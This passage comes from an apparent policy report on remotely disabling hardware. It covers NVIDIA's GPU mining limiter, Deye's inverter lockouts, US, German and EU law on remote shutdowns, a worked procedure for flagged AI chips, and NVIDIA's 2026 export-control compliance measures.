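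The lock hurt homeowners, even though the rule was in Deye's contracts with its distributors. A homeowner who bought an inverter from a local dealer might never have heard of the rule. The homeowner lost the use of the product, while the dealer had already been paid. Some of the reports came from people who live off the grid and may have no other source of power.

The owners also had trouble finding anyone to help. Deye said it could not support the affected inverters because it did not sell them in the United States. It advised owners to contact their vendor or Deye to obtain regulatory approval, which a homeowner could hardly arrange alone. The message on the screen pointed to Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software. Sol-Ark replied that these were not its products, that it had no control over Deye's actions and that it could not provide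 warranty service. According to BornCity, it did offer affected households a replacement inverter at a reduced price from 15 November to 31 December 2024.

Households could therefore get working power again by paying a second time. Neither company's statement to heise online promised to reactivate the original inverters.

Deye had dealt with a similar problem in Germany more gently. The year before, its small inverters had failed to meet a German standard because they lacked a protective relay, so Deye supplied an external relay box and had the product recertified. This fix may have been impractical for inverters that had reached the United States through unauthorised sellers, but it shows that a manufacturer can sometimes correct a safety problem without taking away the product.

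The main facts of the three cases are:

| | Mining limiter | Virtual-machine lock | Deye's authorisation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | GeForce cards are for gamers, not Ethereum miners | Only business cards may run in a virtual machine | Distributors may not sell uncertified inverters in the United States |
| Trigger | The driver detects Ethereum mining | The driver detects a virtual machine | A regular authorisation check fails |
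| Restriction | Mining at about half speed | The driver refuses to run there | A message and, according to press reports, a complete stop |
| Number of devices | Over 80% of that generation's GeForce shipments in mid-2021 | Unknown | "A few", according to Deye |
| How long it held | 19 days at most on the first card; under three months before NiceHash partly defeated the extended version | A few months at most against determined users | Unknown |
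| Who it wrongly hit | Gamers who mined occasionally | Linux users and game developers | Households that had made no agreement with Deye |
| How it ended | NVIDIA apparently withdrew it in October 2022 | NVIDIA lifted it in March 2021 for one virtual machine per card | Sol-Ark offered cheaper replacements |

### What made a lock last

Miners had a much stronger reason than hobbyists to defeat NVIDIA's lock. A miner with 1,000 cards that each earned $5 a day would lose $2,500 a day to the limiter, or more than $900,000 a year. NiceHash could find a way around the lock once and distribute it to everyone, and it presumably expected to gain users by doing so.

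An owner with valuable AI chips would have a similar motive. The neocloud in Johor from the earlier example had 1,000 chips, worth $20 million at the hypothetical price of $20,000 each. If a lock slowed them to 1% of their performance, as in the RAND scheme, the owner could afford to spend a lot on expert help.

NVIDIA's faulty driver shows a risk in any scheme that relies on signed software, because a signature proves who released the software but not that the company meant to release it. An expiry date of 90 days on every driver would have reduced the damage by limiting how long miners could use the faulty one, but honest owners would have had to update at least four times a year. Rollback protection would help only on cards whose owners had installed a newer version, so it would work best with compulsory updates, as in the FlexHEG design.

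NVIDIA's later versions of the limiter did little about cards already on the market. The version that took longest to unlock fully was on cards launched in 2022, about a year after the first limited cards. A company that found a flaw in a lock on data-centre chips might also have to wait for the next generation of chips to fix it properly.

A lock also lasts only as long as the chip maker wants it to. NVIDIA apparently dropped the mining limiter soon after Ethereum mining ended, and the public learned about it because someone tested a card. That did little harm, since the limiter existed mainly to serve NVIDIA's own plans for its products. It would matter more if a chip maker had promised to block unlicensed exports or dangerous training runs and then removed the lock without telling anyone. Outsiders would have to test each new driver to know whether the lock was still in place.

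### How locks hit the wrong people

Each of these locks hurt people whom its maker had little reason to target, because the product could detect only a rough sign of the conduct that the company wanted to stop. False alarms were not the main problem. As far as the reports show, NVIDIA's driver correctly recognised mining and virtual machines, and Deye's check may have correctly identified inverters that distributors should not have sold in the United States.

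NVIDIA wanted to discourage miners who bought large numbers of cards, but the limiter applied equally to a gamer who mined overnight on a single card. The driver could detect the mining calculation but not how many cards the owner had. A more accurate test for virtual machines would not have helped people who played games in a virtual machine either. To allow that, NVIDIA would have needed a different rule, such as the one it adopted in 2021, which allows one virtual machine per card.

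This problem could be worse for AI chips. Ethereum miners all ran the same published algorithm, so NVIDIA knew exactly what to detect. AI training is harder to recognise, so a lock on it could misidentify workloads and also affect users the chip maker didn't intend to restrict.

Microsoft released Windows Vista with a function that severely limited the system if it classified a copy as pirated. Microsoft dropped the function after users complained that it had treated genuine copies as pirated.

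Restrictions applied by mistake did much less harm when they left the product partly usable. A gamer whose card mined at half speed could still play games, and a Linux user with a Code 43 error could still use the card outside the virtual machine. But a household with a stopped inverter couldn't use it at all. This is a reason to restrict only the disputed use where a chip can distinguish it, so that a mistaken decision harms the customer less.

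Buyers also need to know about a restriction before they pay. NVIDIA labelled the boxes of its newly limited cards and did not restrict existing cards, so a miner could choose another product. Homeowners with Deye equipment seem to have learned about the authorisation check from an error message. A buyer of data-centre chips would probably read the contract, but a tenant who rented the chips from a neocloud might not know about the lock. If NVIDIA stopped the 800 chips left in Johor because of the 200 in Shenzhen, the tenants would be in much the same position as those homeowners.

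Deye presented the fact that no person was involved almost as a defence, but a person reviewing each case could have asked who had broken the contract, whether the household had another source of power, and whether warning the distributor would be enough.

### How far home devices predict data centres

Industrial miners are probably the best guide to how data-centre operators would react, because they bought GPUs in bulk to make money. Their case suggests that commercial buyers will bypass a lock if doing so is profitable and carries little risk. NVIDIA could do little to punish a miner who bypassed its lock with NiceHash's software, since the miner could buy the next card from any shop.

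A neocloud depends much more on its supplier than a miner did, so it would have more to lose from defeating a lock. It may need replacement parts, technical support and early access to the next generation of chips, and NVIDIA could refuse all of these if it discovered tampering. A smuggler would not have this worry, so a lock might hold against most legitimate customers but fail against the buyers for whom it matters most.

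Professional buyers also control their networks better than households do. According to a Reuters report on TechCentral, manufacturers build inverters to allow remote access for updates and maintenance, but the utilities that use them typically install firewalls to stop them communicating directly with China. Data-centre operators have the skills to block communication with a chip maker in the same way, which gives the chip maker another reason to prefer an expiring licence to a stop message.

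The utilities' firewalls also suggest how customers might respond to a lock they distrust. Two people cited in the same report said US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. A buyer who reads this may start inspecting the hardware or choose another supplier, even if the manufacturer has never misused its access. Large buyers can also refuse a lock before signing a contract, much as cloud companies refused to pay for Intel On Demand, but a gamer who dislikes NVIDIA's terms has no comparable bargaining power.

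Chip makers might find it harder to learn that someone had defeated a lock on data-centre chips than on gaming cards. Millions of people own gaming cards, and thousands of them can experiment and compare results. NiceHash wanted customers, so it announced that it had defeated the lock on NVIDIA's gaming cards. Fewer people can experiment on expensive data-centre chips, so a flaw might take longer to find, but a smuggler who found one would keep it secret. NVIDIA knew within days that its test driver had unlocked the RTX 3060, but it might not learn for months that a cluster in Shenzhen was running without a valid licence.

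These cases may also make remote locks look worse than they are, because journalists rarely write about a lock that works. NVIDIA's virtual GPU licensing restricts unlicensed machines every day and gets much less attention. Its customers are mostly businesses that know about the licence before they buy, and they can end the restriction by paying. A customer whose chips were stopped over a suspected export breach could not do that, so the success of virtual GPU licensing is only a partial guide to how export locks would work out.

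## What the law requires before a seller disables a product

If a chip maker disabled a customer's chips over a suspected breach of its terms, the customer could sue. The outcome would depend largely on who owned the chips and what the customer had agreed to.

### Sale, lease and licence

A customer who has paid in full for a chip still owns it after breaking the sales contract. The seller can claim compensation or ask a court to order the customer to comply, but it has no general right to disable the chip. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) points out that remotely disabling someone's device would be a crime without the contract, citing the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A seller therefore needs the owner's consent to enforce its terms remotely.

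A company that leases out a chip still owns it and can normally take it back if the customer defaults. When a customer instead borrows against a chip, the customer owns it, but the lender can seize it if the customer stops paying. Some neoclouds have loans of this kind.

A software licence is only permission to copy and run a program, and the licensor can end it if the customer breaks the conditions. NVIDIA can therefore end the right to run its driver, even on a chip it has sold. A customer who kept using the driver would risk a copyright claim. But ending the licence doesn't by itself give NVIDIA the right to disable the driver remotely on the customer's machine.

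### Why a patent does not help after a sale

A chip maker cannot use patent law to enforce conditions on how people use the chips it has sold. The US Supreme Court ruled this out in 2017, in a case about printer cartridges. Without that ruling, a chip maker might have been able to sue even users who never signed a contract with it, because using a patented invention without permission is infringement.

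Lexmark sold some cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and to return the empties only to Lexmark. A microchip on each discounted cartridge prevented refilling. Other companies bought the empties, got around the microchips, and refilled and resold the cartridges. Lexmark sued for patent infringement and lost. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International*, Chief Justice Roberts (2017) wrote that a sale ends all the seller's patent rights in the item, which becomes the buyer's "private, individual property". This rule, called patent exhaustion, applies whatever restrictions the seller attaches. The Court also applied it to cartridges that Lexmark had sold abroad, although Justice Ginsburg dissented on that point.

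After a sale, a seller may still be able to enforce a restriction on use or resale under contract law, according to Justia's summary of the ruling in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017). But Lexmark's contracts were with its first customers, and the companies refilling the cartridges had never agreed to them.

A chip maker would have the same difficulty enforcing its terms against later buyers. Suppose the neocloud in Johor promised not to resell its chips, then sold 200 of them to a company in Shenzhen. NVIDIA could sue the neocloud for breaking its promise, but the contract wouldn't bind the Shenzhen company, which never accepted it, and a US patent claim against that company would fail. A technical lock would still stop the chips because it stays on them through every resale.

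The Court described Lexmark's microchip but did not rule on whether it was lawful, so the decision doesn't settle whether technical locks are legal. Opponents of these locks can still draw an argument from it, because Roberts traced exhaustion to an old rule against restricting the resale of goods, which the English judge Edward Coke set out in the 17th century. A lock that makes a resold chip useless has much the same effect as the restrictions Coke objected to.

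### Self-help by lenders and lessors

American rules on acting without a court come mostly from repossession. When a borrower defaults, a lender may usually take back the goods itself if it can do so without a "breach of the peace". According to Crootof, a lender has to involve the state if the borrower protests or keeps the goods in a locked building. Courts in Connecticut and New York have treated a spoken objection alone as enough to require this. The parties cannot agree to waive the ban on breaching the peace. The Connecticut General Statutes' *Agreement on standards concerning rights and duties* lets them set their own standards for some of a lender's duties, but not for this ban.

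The rule limits remote enforcement much less, because remote enforcement doesn't require a confrontation. Car lenders already use starter-interrupt devices, which can prevent a car from starting a few days after a missed payment. Crootof describes the practice as lawful. Similarly, a chip could stop running when its operating licence expired, even inside a locked data centre that a repossession agent could not enter.

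Connecticut allows a lender to use electronic self-help only if the borrower has separately agreed, and only after 15 days' notice, according to the text published by FindLaw. A business counts as having agreed if the contract contains a clause that specifically authorises electronic self-help. The notice must also state the breach that the lender alleges, according to LegalFix's *Section 42a-9-609*. Trellis' *Default procedure* gives matching rules for leases.

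In Connecticut, using electronic means to find the goods also counts as self-help. A lender might therefore have to give 15 days' notice before locating a defaulting neocloud's chips by timing their replies, and a dishonest borrower could use that time to hide them.

These laws apply to lenders and lessors, so they neither authorise nor restrain a chip maker that has already been paid in full. They are still a useful model because they deal with the same act of disabling a product.

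### Self-help by software companies

Section 816 of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for software contracts, covered vendors that cancelled a customer's licence and wanted to disable the software electronically. Virginia adopted a version of UCITA. The Code of Virginia's *Limitations on electronic self-help* (2006) bans this kind of disabling in mass-market transactions, which probably include a gamer's download of NVIDIA's driver. In other transactions, the customer must separately agree to a term that allows the disabling.

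Section 816 also required the vendor to give notice and wait 15 days before disabling the software. ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, doubted that this gave a customer enough time to brief a lawyer, prepare the papers, get a hearing and obtain a ruling. Some courts could not schedule a hearing that quickly. Customers could claim consequential damages, meaning compensation for knock-on losses such as lost business, if the vendor had not given the required notice or if it had reason to know that disabling the software would seriously harm the health or safety of third parties.

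Only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act. It was due to take effect in Virginia on 1 July 2001, according to FindLaw's *Enactment of UCITA in Virginia*. Electronic self-help was still on the UCITA Standby Committee's *Agenda* (2001) that November. The commissioners behind the act changed the model text in 2002 to ban electronic self-help, and in 2003 they stopped promoting the act to other states. Virginia kept its own version of the section, *Limitations on electronic self-help*, which was still in the Code of Virginia on 14 August 2026.

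Virginia's law is also relevant to operating licences that expire, because it allows some automatic limits on software, such as a program that stops at the end of an agreed term. LegalFix's *Electronic regulation of performance* shows that a vendor may not use these limits as a remedy for breach, and that deliberate acts of self-help must follow the stricter rules. A limit that "operates automatically without regard to breach" does not count as a deliberate act of self-help.

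An operating licence that expired for every customer on the same schedule would seem to qualify. But if the chip maker renewed every licence except that of a customer it accused of smuggling, the refusal would look like a remedy for breach. The chip maker could reply that it did nothing to the chip and only declined to sign a new licence file. A court might not accept that, because the chip maker designed the chip to stop working without the file.

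Courts have decided few disputes over disabled software. In the best-known dispute, Revlon, a cosmetics company, withheld payment in 1990 for inventory software that it considered faulty, and the supplier, Logisticon, disabled the software over a telephone line. Revlon's main distribution centres stood idle for about three days. Revlon sued, but the companies settled before a court ruled.

In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement* (1991), a supplier had remotely deactivated the software of dealers who had stopped paying. A federal court in Minnesota sided with the supplier because the contracts allowed the deactivation. In *Franks & Son v. Information Solutions* (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma blocked a supplier from using a shutdown code that the customer had not known about. These are old trial-court decisions about unpaid bills, so they are weak evidence of how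 a judge would treat a disputed location reading. But they suggest that a chip maker with a hidden off-switch would be at a disadvantage in court.

### Crootof's case for liability

Crootof argues that the customer's consent protects companies too well. The torts of conversion and trespass to chattels normally protect people's belongings, but only if the owner did not consent. A company that mentions remote shutdowns in its terms can say that the customer agreed to them. The law also implies a warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use, but it concerns their condition at the time of sale, and companies can usually disclaim it. Product-liability law covers faults in manufacture, design and warnings, but a deliberate shutdown does not fit any of these well.

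She also worries about what companies do with this freedom. One driver told reporters that his car kept shutting down even when he was up to date with his payments. Another driver's loan contract barred her from leaving a four-county area. When she fled her abusive husband to a shelter outside that area, the lender sent a tow truck for the car. The restriction resembles a chip maker's territory condition, and location data would have correctly shown that she breached it.

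Crootof proposes a new duty for companies to avoid remote interference that creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury or property damage. Courts could read this into contracts as an implied warranty of reasonable interference. They could also recognise an "interference defect", a new kind of product defect, when a remote change makes a device dangerous or switches off a critical service that people rely on.

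She would make the standard depend on why the company acted. It would be stricter for a company that changed its policy for its own benefit than for one trying to comply with a new regulation. She finds cases where the customer broke the terms harder to judge. People who stop paying for a subscription can expect to lose it, but a company that writes the rule, detects the breach and carries out the penalty is judging its own case.

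The main objection to Crootof's argument, much of which she concedes, is that cheap enforcement also helps customers. Lenders that use starter-interrupt devices can finance cars for people they would otherwise refuse. Remote shutdowns also replace some physical repossessions, which can turn violent. If liability made remote shutdowns expensive, lenders might charge more or turn risky borrowers away. A chip maker could make a similar argument about neoclouds in places where smuggling is common, because it might sell to them only if it could disable the chips later.

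However, Crootof does not propose to ban remote shutdowns, and a company could meet much of the duty she proposes by warning people first and checking what they use the device for. Those precautions are cheap for a chip maker with a few thousand business customers. The argument about access is stronger against a rule that made companies pay for every mistake, even if they had been careful.

Her proposal would help a neocloud less than a household, because she is concerned with injuries and damaged property, and a neocloud with stopped chips mostly loses rent. American courts often refuse tort claims for purely financial losses, so the neocloud would have to rely on its contract, subject to the liability limits in it. Its tenants would be worse off. Like the homeowners with Deye inverters, they may never have agreed to the manufacturer's terms, but unlike the homeowners, they do not own the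 equipment, which weakens any claim that someone interfered with their property.

### The German battery ruling

German courts have been much stricter. Renault sold electric cars whose batteries customers leased from its bank. The bank's standard terms let it block recharging remotely if it ended a lease early because of a breach. According to Basic Tutorials' *BGH*, the bank gave customers 14 days' warning, and a consumer association in Saxony sued over the clause. The association won on appeal in Düsseldorf in 2021. Kainer and Halkenhäuser, who based a law-school exercise on the case, note that Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld that judgment.

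The Federal Court ruled on 26 October 2022 that the clause was void, at least against consumers, because it put them at an unreasonable disadvantage. Noerr's *New ruling on a clause regarding remote deactivation of an e-car battery* gives the court's reasons. If a customer and a lessor disagree about whether a lease has ended, the lessor normally has to act to get its property back. Under the clause, a customer with a valid lease had to act instead to keep using the battery. A customer who lawfully withheld rent because of a fault would also risk losing the battery.

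The court also considered that blocking the battery disabled the car, because the customer could not fit a battery from another manufacturer. The customer owned the car, which was worth much more than the battery. The court thought the bank could protect itself by claiming compensation for unauthorised use or by asking for a deposit at the start.

The bank lost even though it still owned the batteries, and a chip maker that has sold its chips has a weaker claim to control them. The clause also failed despite two weeks' notice, although 15 days' notice is enough in Connecticut if the borrower has agreed. However, AI chips are often the most expensive part of a server, so a chip maker could argue that it was not using a cheap component to disable a valuable machine.

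It is unclear whether a German neocloud would win the same case. The section of the civil code that the court applied also covers standard terms between businesses, but judges may expect a company to protect its own interests better than a car owner does. A chip maker that negotiated the clause individually would have a better chance of winning, because the section covers only standard terms.

### Territory and data in the European Union

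EU law limits a seller's power to divide the single market. A supplier may generally stop a distributor from seeking customers in a territory reserved for someone else, but not from filling unsolicited orders. The Geo-blocking Regulation also restricts traders from refusing customers because they come from another member state. Both rules can protect companies as well as consumers. A lock that disabled a chip when it moved from Poland to Germany would probably conflict with EU law, but a lock that disabled it in China would not divide the single market.

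The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more relevant to detecting a breach than to stopping a chip. It gives users of connected products a right to the data the products generate, and the manufacturer needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data for its own purposes. A chip maker that collected telemetry to look for breaches would therefore need to say so in the contract. The Act also protects businesses against some unfair data terms that another company imposes on them.

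The Data Act may not cover a neocloud's servers, however. It excludes products whose main function is to store, process or transmit data for someone other than the user, and a neocloud processes data for its tenants. The act probably does cover a company that runs chips for its own research.

Some of these rules protect only consumers, while others also cover a company that buys chips in bulk:

| Rule | Does it protect consumers? | Does it protect business buyers? |
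|---|---|---|
| Patent exhaustion (US) | Yes | Yes |
| No breach of the peace (US loans and leases) | Yes | Yes |
| Consent and 15 days' notice (Connecticut loans and leases) | Yes, and they must agree separately | Yes, but a specific clause counts as agreement |
| Consent and notice before disabling software (Virginia) | The law bans it in mass-market transactions | Yes, and the ban may cover ordinary retail purchases |
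| Battery ruling (Germany) | Yes | Undecided |
| Limits on territorial restrictions (EU) | Yes | Yes |
| Unfair data terms (EU Data Act) | No, other consumer law applies | Yes, if the act covers the product |

### When an owner breaks the lock

An owner who thinks a lock is unlawful may try to remove it. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and from selling tools for doing so. Drivers and firmware are copyrighted, so a chip maker could try to use the act against anyone who defeats its licence check.

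*Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) limits that strategy. Chamberlain made garage-door openers that accepted a changing code from the owner's remote control. Skylink sold a universal remote that sent three fixed codes in a row. If the first did not open the door, the next two made the opener resynchronise and open it. Chamberlain argued that this bypassed the measure protecting its copyrighted software.

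A federal appeals court disagreed with Chamberlain. It required Chamberlain to show that the access was unauthorised and had some connection to copyright infringement. Chamberlain showed neither, since its customers were only opening their own garages. The court also worried that Chamberlain's reading of the law would let any company put a little software in a product and use it to escape antitrust law and the right of fair use.

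The owner of a locked chip could make the same argument, because using your own chip infringes nobody's copyright. But Chamberlain had not forbidden its customers to use other remotes, while NVIDIA's licences contain many explicit restrictions. Removing a check from firmware also usually means copying and altering the code, which may itself infringe copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California, where NVIDIA is based, declined to require a connection to infringement.

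Lexmark also tried to use the DMCA to protect its printer microchips. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), another appeals court found that Lexmark was unlikely to succeed against a company that sold replacements, partly because anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could already read the program inside. A chip maker therefore cannot be sure that the DMCA will work against people who defeat a commercial lock. Even where the DMCA applies, it only forbids breaking the lock, and the chip maker still needs a legal basis for disabling the chip.

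### A procedure for 200 suspect chips

Suppose an American neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and promised to keep them at its own sites in the United States unless the chip maker agrees otherwise. For a week, 200 of them reply too slowly to confirm that they are still there. A test that wrongly flagged 0.5% of chips that hadn't moved would flag only about 50, so test error alone probably doesn't explain the slow replies, but one faulty network switch could.

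No single law sets out what the chip maker must do next. The rules above suggest these steps, some of which are only good practice:

| Step | What the chip maker does | Is it a legal requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear consent | Gets separate agreement to a clause that describes the checks and the restriction | Yes in practice, since a shutdown without consent may be a tort or a crime |
| Evidence | Compares the replies with shipping records and a site inspection | No general rule, but it may have to prove the breach in court |
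| Human review | Has someone outside the sales team decide whether to proceed | Prudent only |
| Notice | Names the chips, the alleged breach and the date of any restriction | Required for Connecticut loans and leases and for Virginia software licences; elsewhere the contract decides |
| Time to cure | Gives the customer 30 days to explain or fix the problem | Required if the contract promises it, otherwise mostly prudent |
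| Exemption for critical uses | Leaves a chip running if stopping it could injure someone | Partly: Virginia's law and ordinary negligence law may make the chip maker pay for the harm |
| Appeal | Lets the customer challenge the decision before the restriction starts | Prudent only, though the customer can still go to court or arbitration |
| Compensation | Pays a fixed daily amount for chips it stopped by mistake | Prudent to promise; a court may award damages anyway |

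The chip maker spends five days gathering evidence, then sends the notice. It chooses 30 days because NVIDIA's enterprise licence already gives customers that long to fix a breach, and because ACC's objection to 15 days would apply here too. During this time the neocloud accounts for most of the chips:

- 120 are where they should be, behind a faulty switch. A hospital rents 40 of them to analyse scans.
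- 50 are at an American research company, which bought them without the chip maker's permission.
- 30 are missing, and the neocloud cannot explain why.

The chip maker clears the 120 chips. The sale of the 50 was a breach, but the chip maker knows where they are and can ask the new owner to accept its terms. It restricts only the 30 missing chips, or 0.3% of the fleet. Lenders often negotiated with borrowers first when repossession was expensive, and Crootof warns that automatic enforcement removes the incentive to negotiate.

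Stopping all 200 chips on the first day would have done much more harm. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the 120 chips not involved in the violation bring in $5,760 a day, so 35 days of downtime would have cost the neocloud about $200,000. The hospital would have lost its analysis without warning. A chip maker might not know that a hospital was renting the chips, so it should use the notice to ask about critical uses. The neocloud would have an incentive to exaggerate how critical those uses are, so the chip maker could ask for a signed statement from the tenant.

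Waiting lets a guilty customer carry on for longer. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 200 chips could do about 2 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, or 0.2% of the 10^26 in the hypothetical safety term. For most breaches, that seems acceptable if waiting helps avoid mistakes. It would be less acceptable if a customer had diverted 50,000 chips. The chip maker could then shorten the notice period if the contract and local law allowed it.

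The chip maker would have to keep signing new operating licences throughout the 30-day notice period, even for chips it suspected were in the wrong hands. If each licence lasted 11.6 days and the chip maker stopped renewing when it sent the notice, a chip with one spare licence would stop working after 12 to 23 days.

An immediate danger can justify disabling a product first and explaining why afterwards. In March 2022 a battery manufacturer remotely shut down about 66,000 home batteries in Germany after three of them caused small explosions in houses, according to a court decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). A suspected breach of contract rarely involves such an emergency. The batteries' owners had also broken no rule, and the decision concerns a dispute over the guarantee on one of the batteries, so a manufacturer can face claims even after a shutdown for safety.

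The clause on compensation would be the biggest change from current practice. The liability limits in NVIDIA's driver and CUDA licences would cover only a few hours' rent for a single chip in this example. Those limits might fail in court. Crootof quotes a survey finding that most US states will not enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence or intentional acts. Stopping a chip is intentional, although the chip maker would say it made an honest mistake about the evidence. A fixed payment of, say, twice the daily rent would avoid that argument and give the chip maker a financial reason to check its evidence before stopping a chip.

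## Enforcing export rules through the supplier's contract

A government can use a supplier's contracts to enforce export rules in places its officials cannot easily reach. The government makes the supplier responsible for finding out where its chips are and who uses them, and the supplier refuses to sell to customers who won't provide that information. Customers abroad who may care little about American law cooperate because they want the chips. NVIDIA's dealings with neoclouds in late 2026 show how this works and where it falls short.

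### NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software for data-centre chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the press release, which describes the software as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

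Under the new requirement, a neocloud must produce evidence for a US agency in order to keep doing business with a private company, even if no law in its own country requires it.

NVIDIA also created posts for a chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board, and a vice-president, who will lead a team that assesses the national security risk of "products, services and customers".

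NVIDIA did not announce a start date for the requirement or explain how it would verify locations during an audit, as TecnoAndroid points out. The company also named no penalties and disclosed no enforcement procedure, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It is unclear which companies count as neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" overseas providers that specialise in AI computing, which might leave out a telephone company that rents out chips as a sideline.

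Chips that customers already own are another gap. A neocloud that bought its chips under an earlier contract has no duty to accept a new condition unless that contract lets NVIDIA add one. If the neocloud declined, NVIDIA's obvious penalty would be to refuse its next order.

A neocloud could also comply only partly. Suppose the neocloud in Johor enrolled 800 of its 1,000 chips and left out the 200 it had sent to Shenzhen. NVIDIA could detect this by comparing the enrolled serial numbers with its sales records, but those records may be incomplete when chips pass through server makers and distributors. An inspector who counted the machines would also notice the missing chips, which is a good reason to continue site checks.

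At least one reseller seems willing to accept the bargain. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

### The Commerce Department's rule on remote access

Eleven days before the announcement, the Commerce Department gave NVIDIA a strong reason to learn more about its customers. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency published an interim final rule on 19 November to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Interim final rules take effect before the agency has considered public comments, and BIS is accepting comments on this one for 60 days.

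Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of these chips as companies built data centres there to serve China.

The rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

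"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule replaces, would have let companies export small orders without a licence, and its limit for a small order was more than twice as high.

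A neocloud cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between two sites, because BIS adds together data centres that operate as one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those in online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

The rule also restricts exports by destination. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. A supplier is exempt if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the supplier sends monthly reports to BIS. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies. NVIDIA would need a licence for its next shipment to the neocloud in Johor unless the neocloud were American-owned and NVIDIA sent the monthly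 reports.

The supplier has most of the duties before delivery. It must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and keep records of the answers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that later serving restricted companies above the threshold would require one.

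After delivery, much of the responsibility passes to the data centre. If it later starts such a service, it needs its own licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

The rule deals with uncooperative data centres through what it counts as a supplier's "knowledge". According to Holland & Knight, if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal more mildly, as a warning sign. On either reading, a supplier that ships anyway takes a legal risk. NVIDIA can protect itself by making answers to its questions a condition of sale.

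This also weakens a company's incentive not to look for diversion. If it asks few questions, it finds little and can say that little exists. In early October, NVIDIA called the diversion found by authorities and journalists insignificant, according to Infobae, which was relaying an MIT Technology Review report. Four months earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren had listed criminal cases involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips and $510 million of diverted servers, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Those figures come from prosecutors' allegations, but they show why Congress was unlikely to accept NVIDIA's word.

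NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, after reports of his relationship with a former executive of a customer under investigation for smuggling. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" and said he would demand that NVIDIA preserve all documents relating to the inquiry (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If NVIDIA records more about its customers, Congress can ask to see more, including any warnings the company received and ignored.

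Fleet Intelligence only partly meets the new rule's requirements. The rule also depends on who rents the chips, so NVIDIA needs information about the neocloud's customers. The law firms describe no duty to install tracking software, so NVIDIA appears to have added that condition itself.

### The conditions that NVIDIA has not published

NVIDIA has reportedly started asking for those customer lists. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, and several other reports about conditions on supply. They differ in how far NVIDIA has confirmed them:

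| Condition | Where it was reported | Has NVIDIA confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds outside the US must use Fleet Intelligence | NVIDIA's announcement | Yes |
| NVIDIA inspects sites after delivery | NVIDIA's announcement | Yes |
| Neoclouds must list their customers and each one's capacity needs before NVIDIA allocates chips | The Information | No, it declined to comment |
| NVIDIA can reclaim chips if the data centre is late | The Information | No, it declined to comment |
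| NVIDIA will not sell to companies that rent more than half their GPU capacity to Chinese firms | Faisal, who names no original report | Faisal attributes it to NVIDIA but cites no document |
| Sellers will not supply a neocloud that rents any capacity to Chinese firms | CNBC, 26 November | This is the distributors' condition, not NVIDIA's |
| Manufacturers must pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia | Financial Times | Faisal gives no response from NVIDIA |

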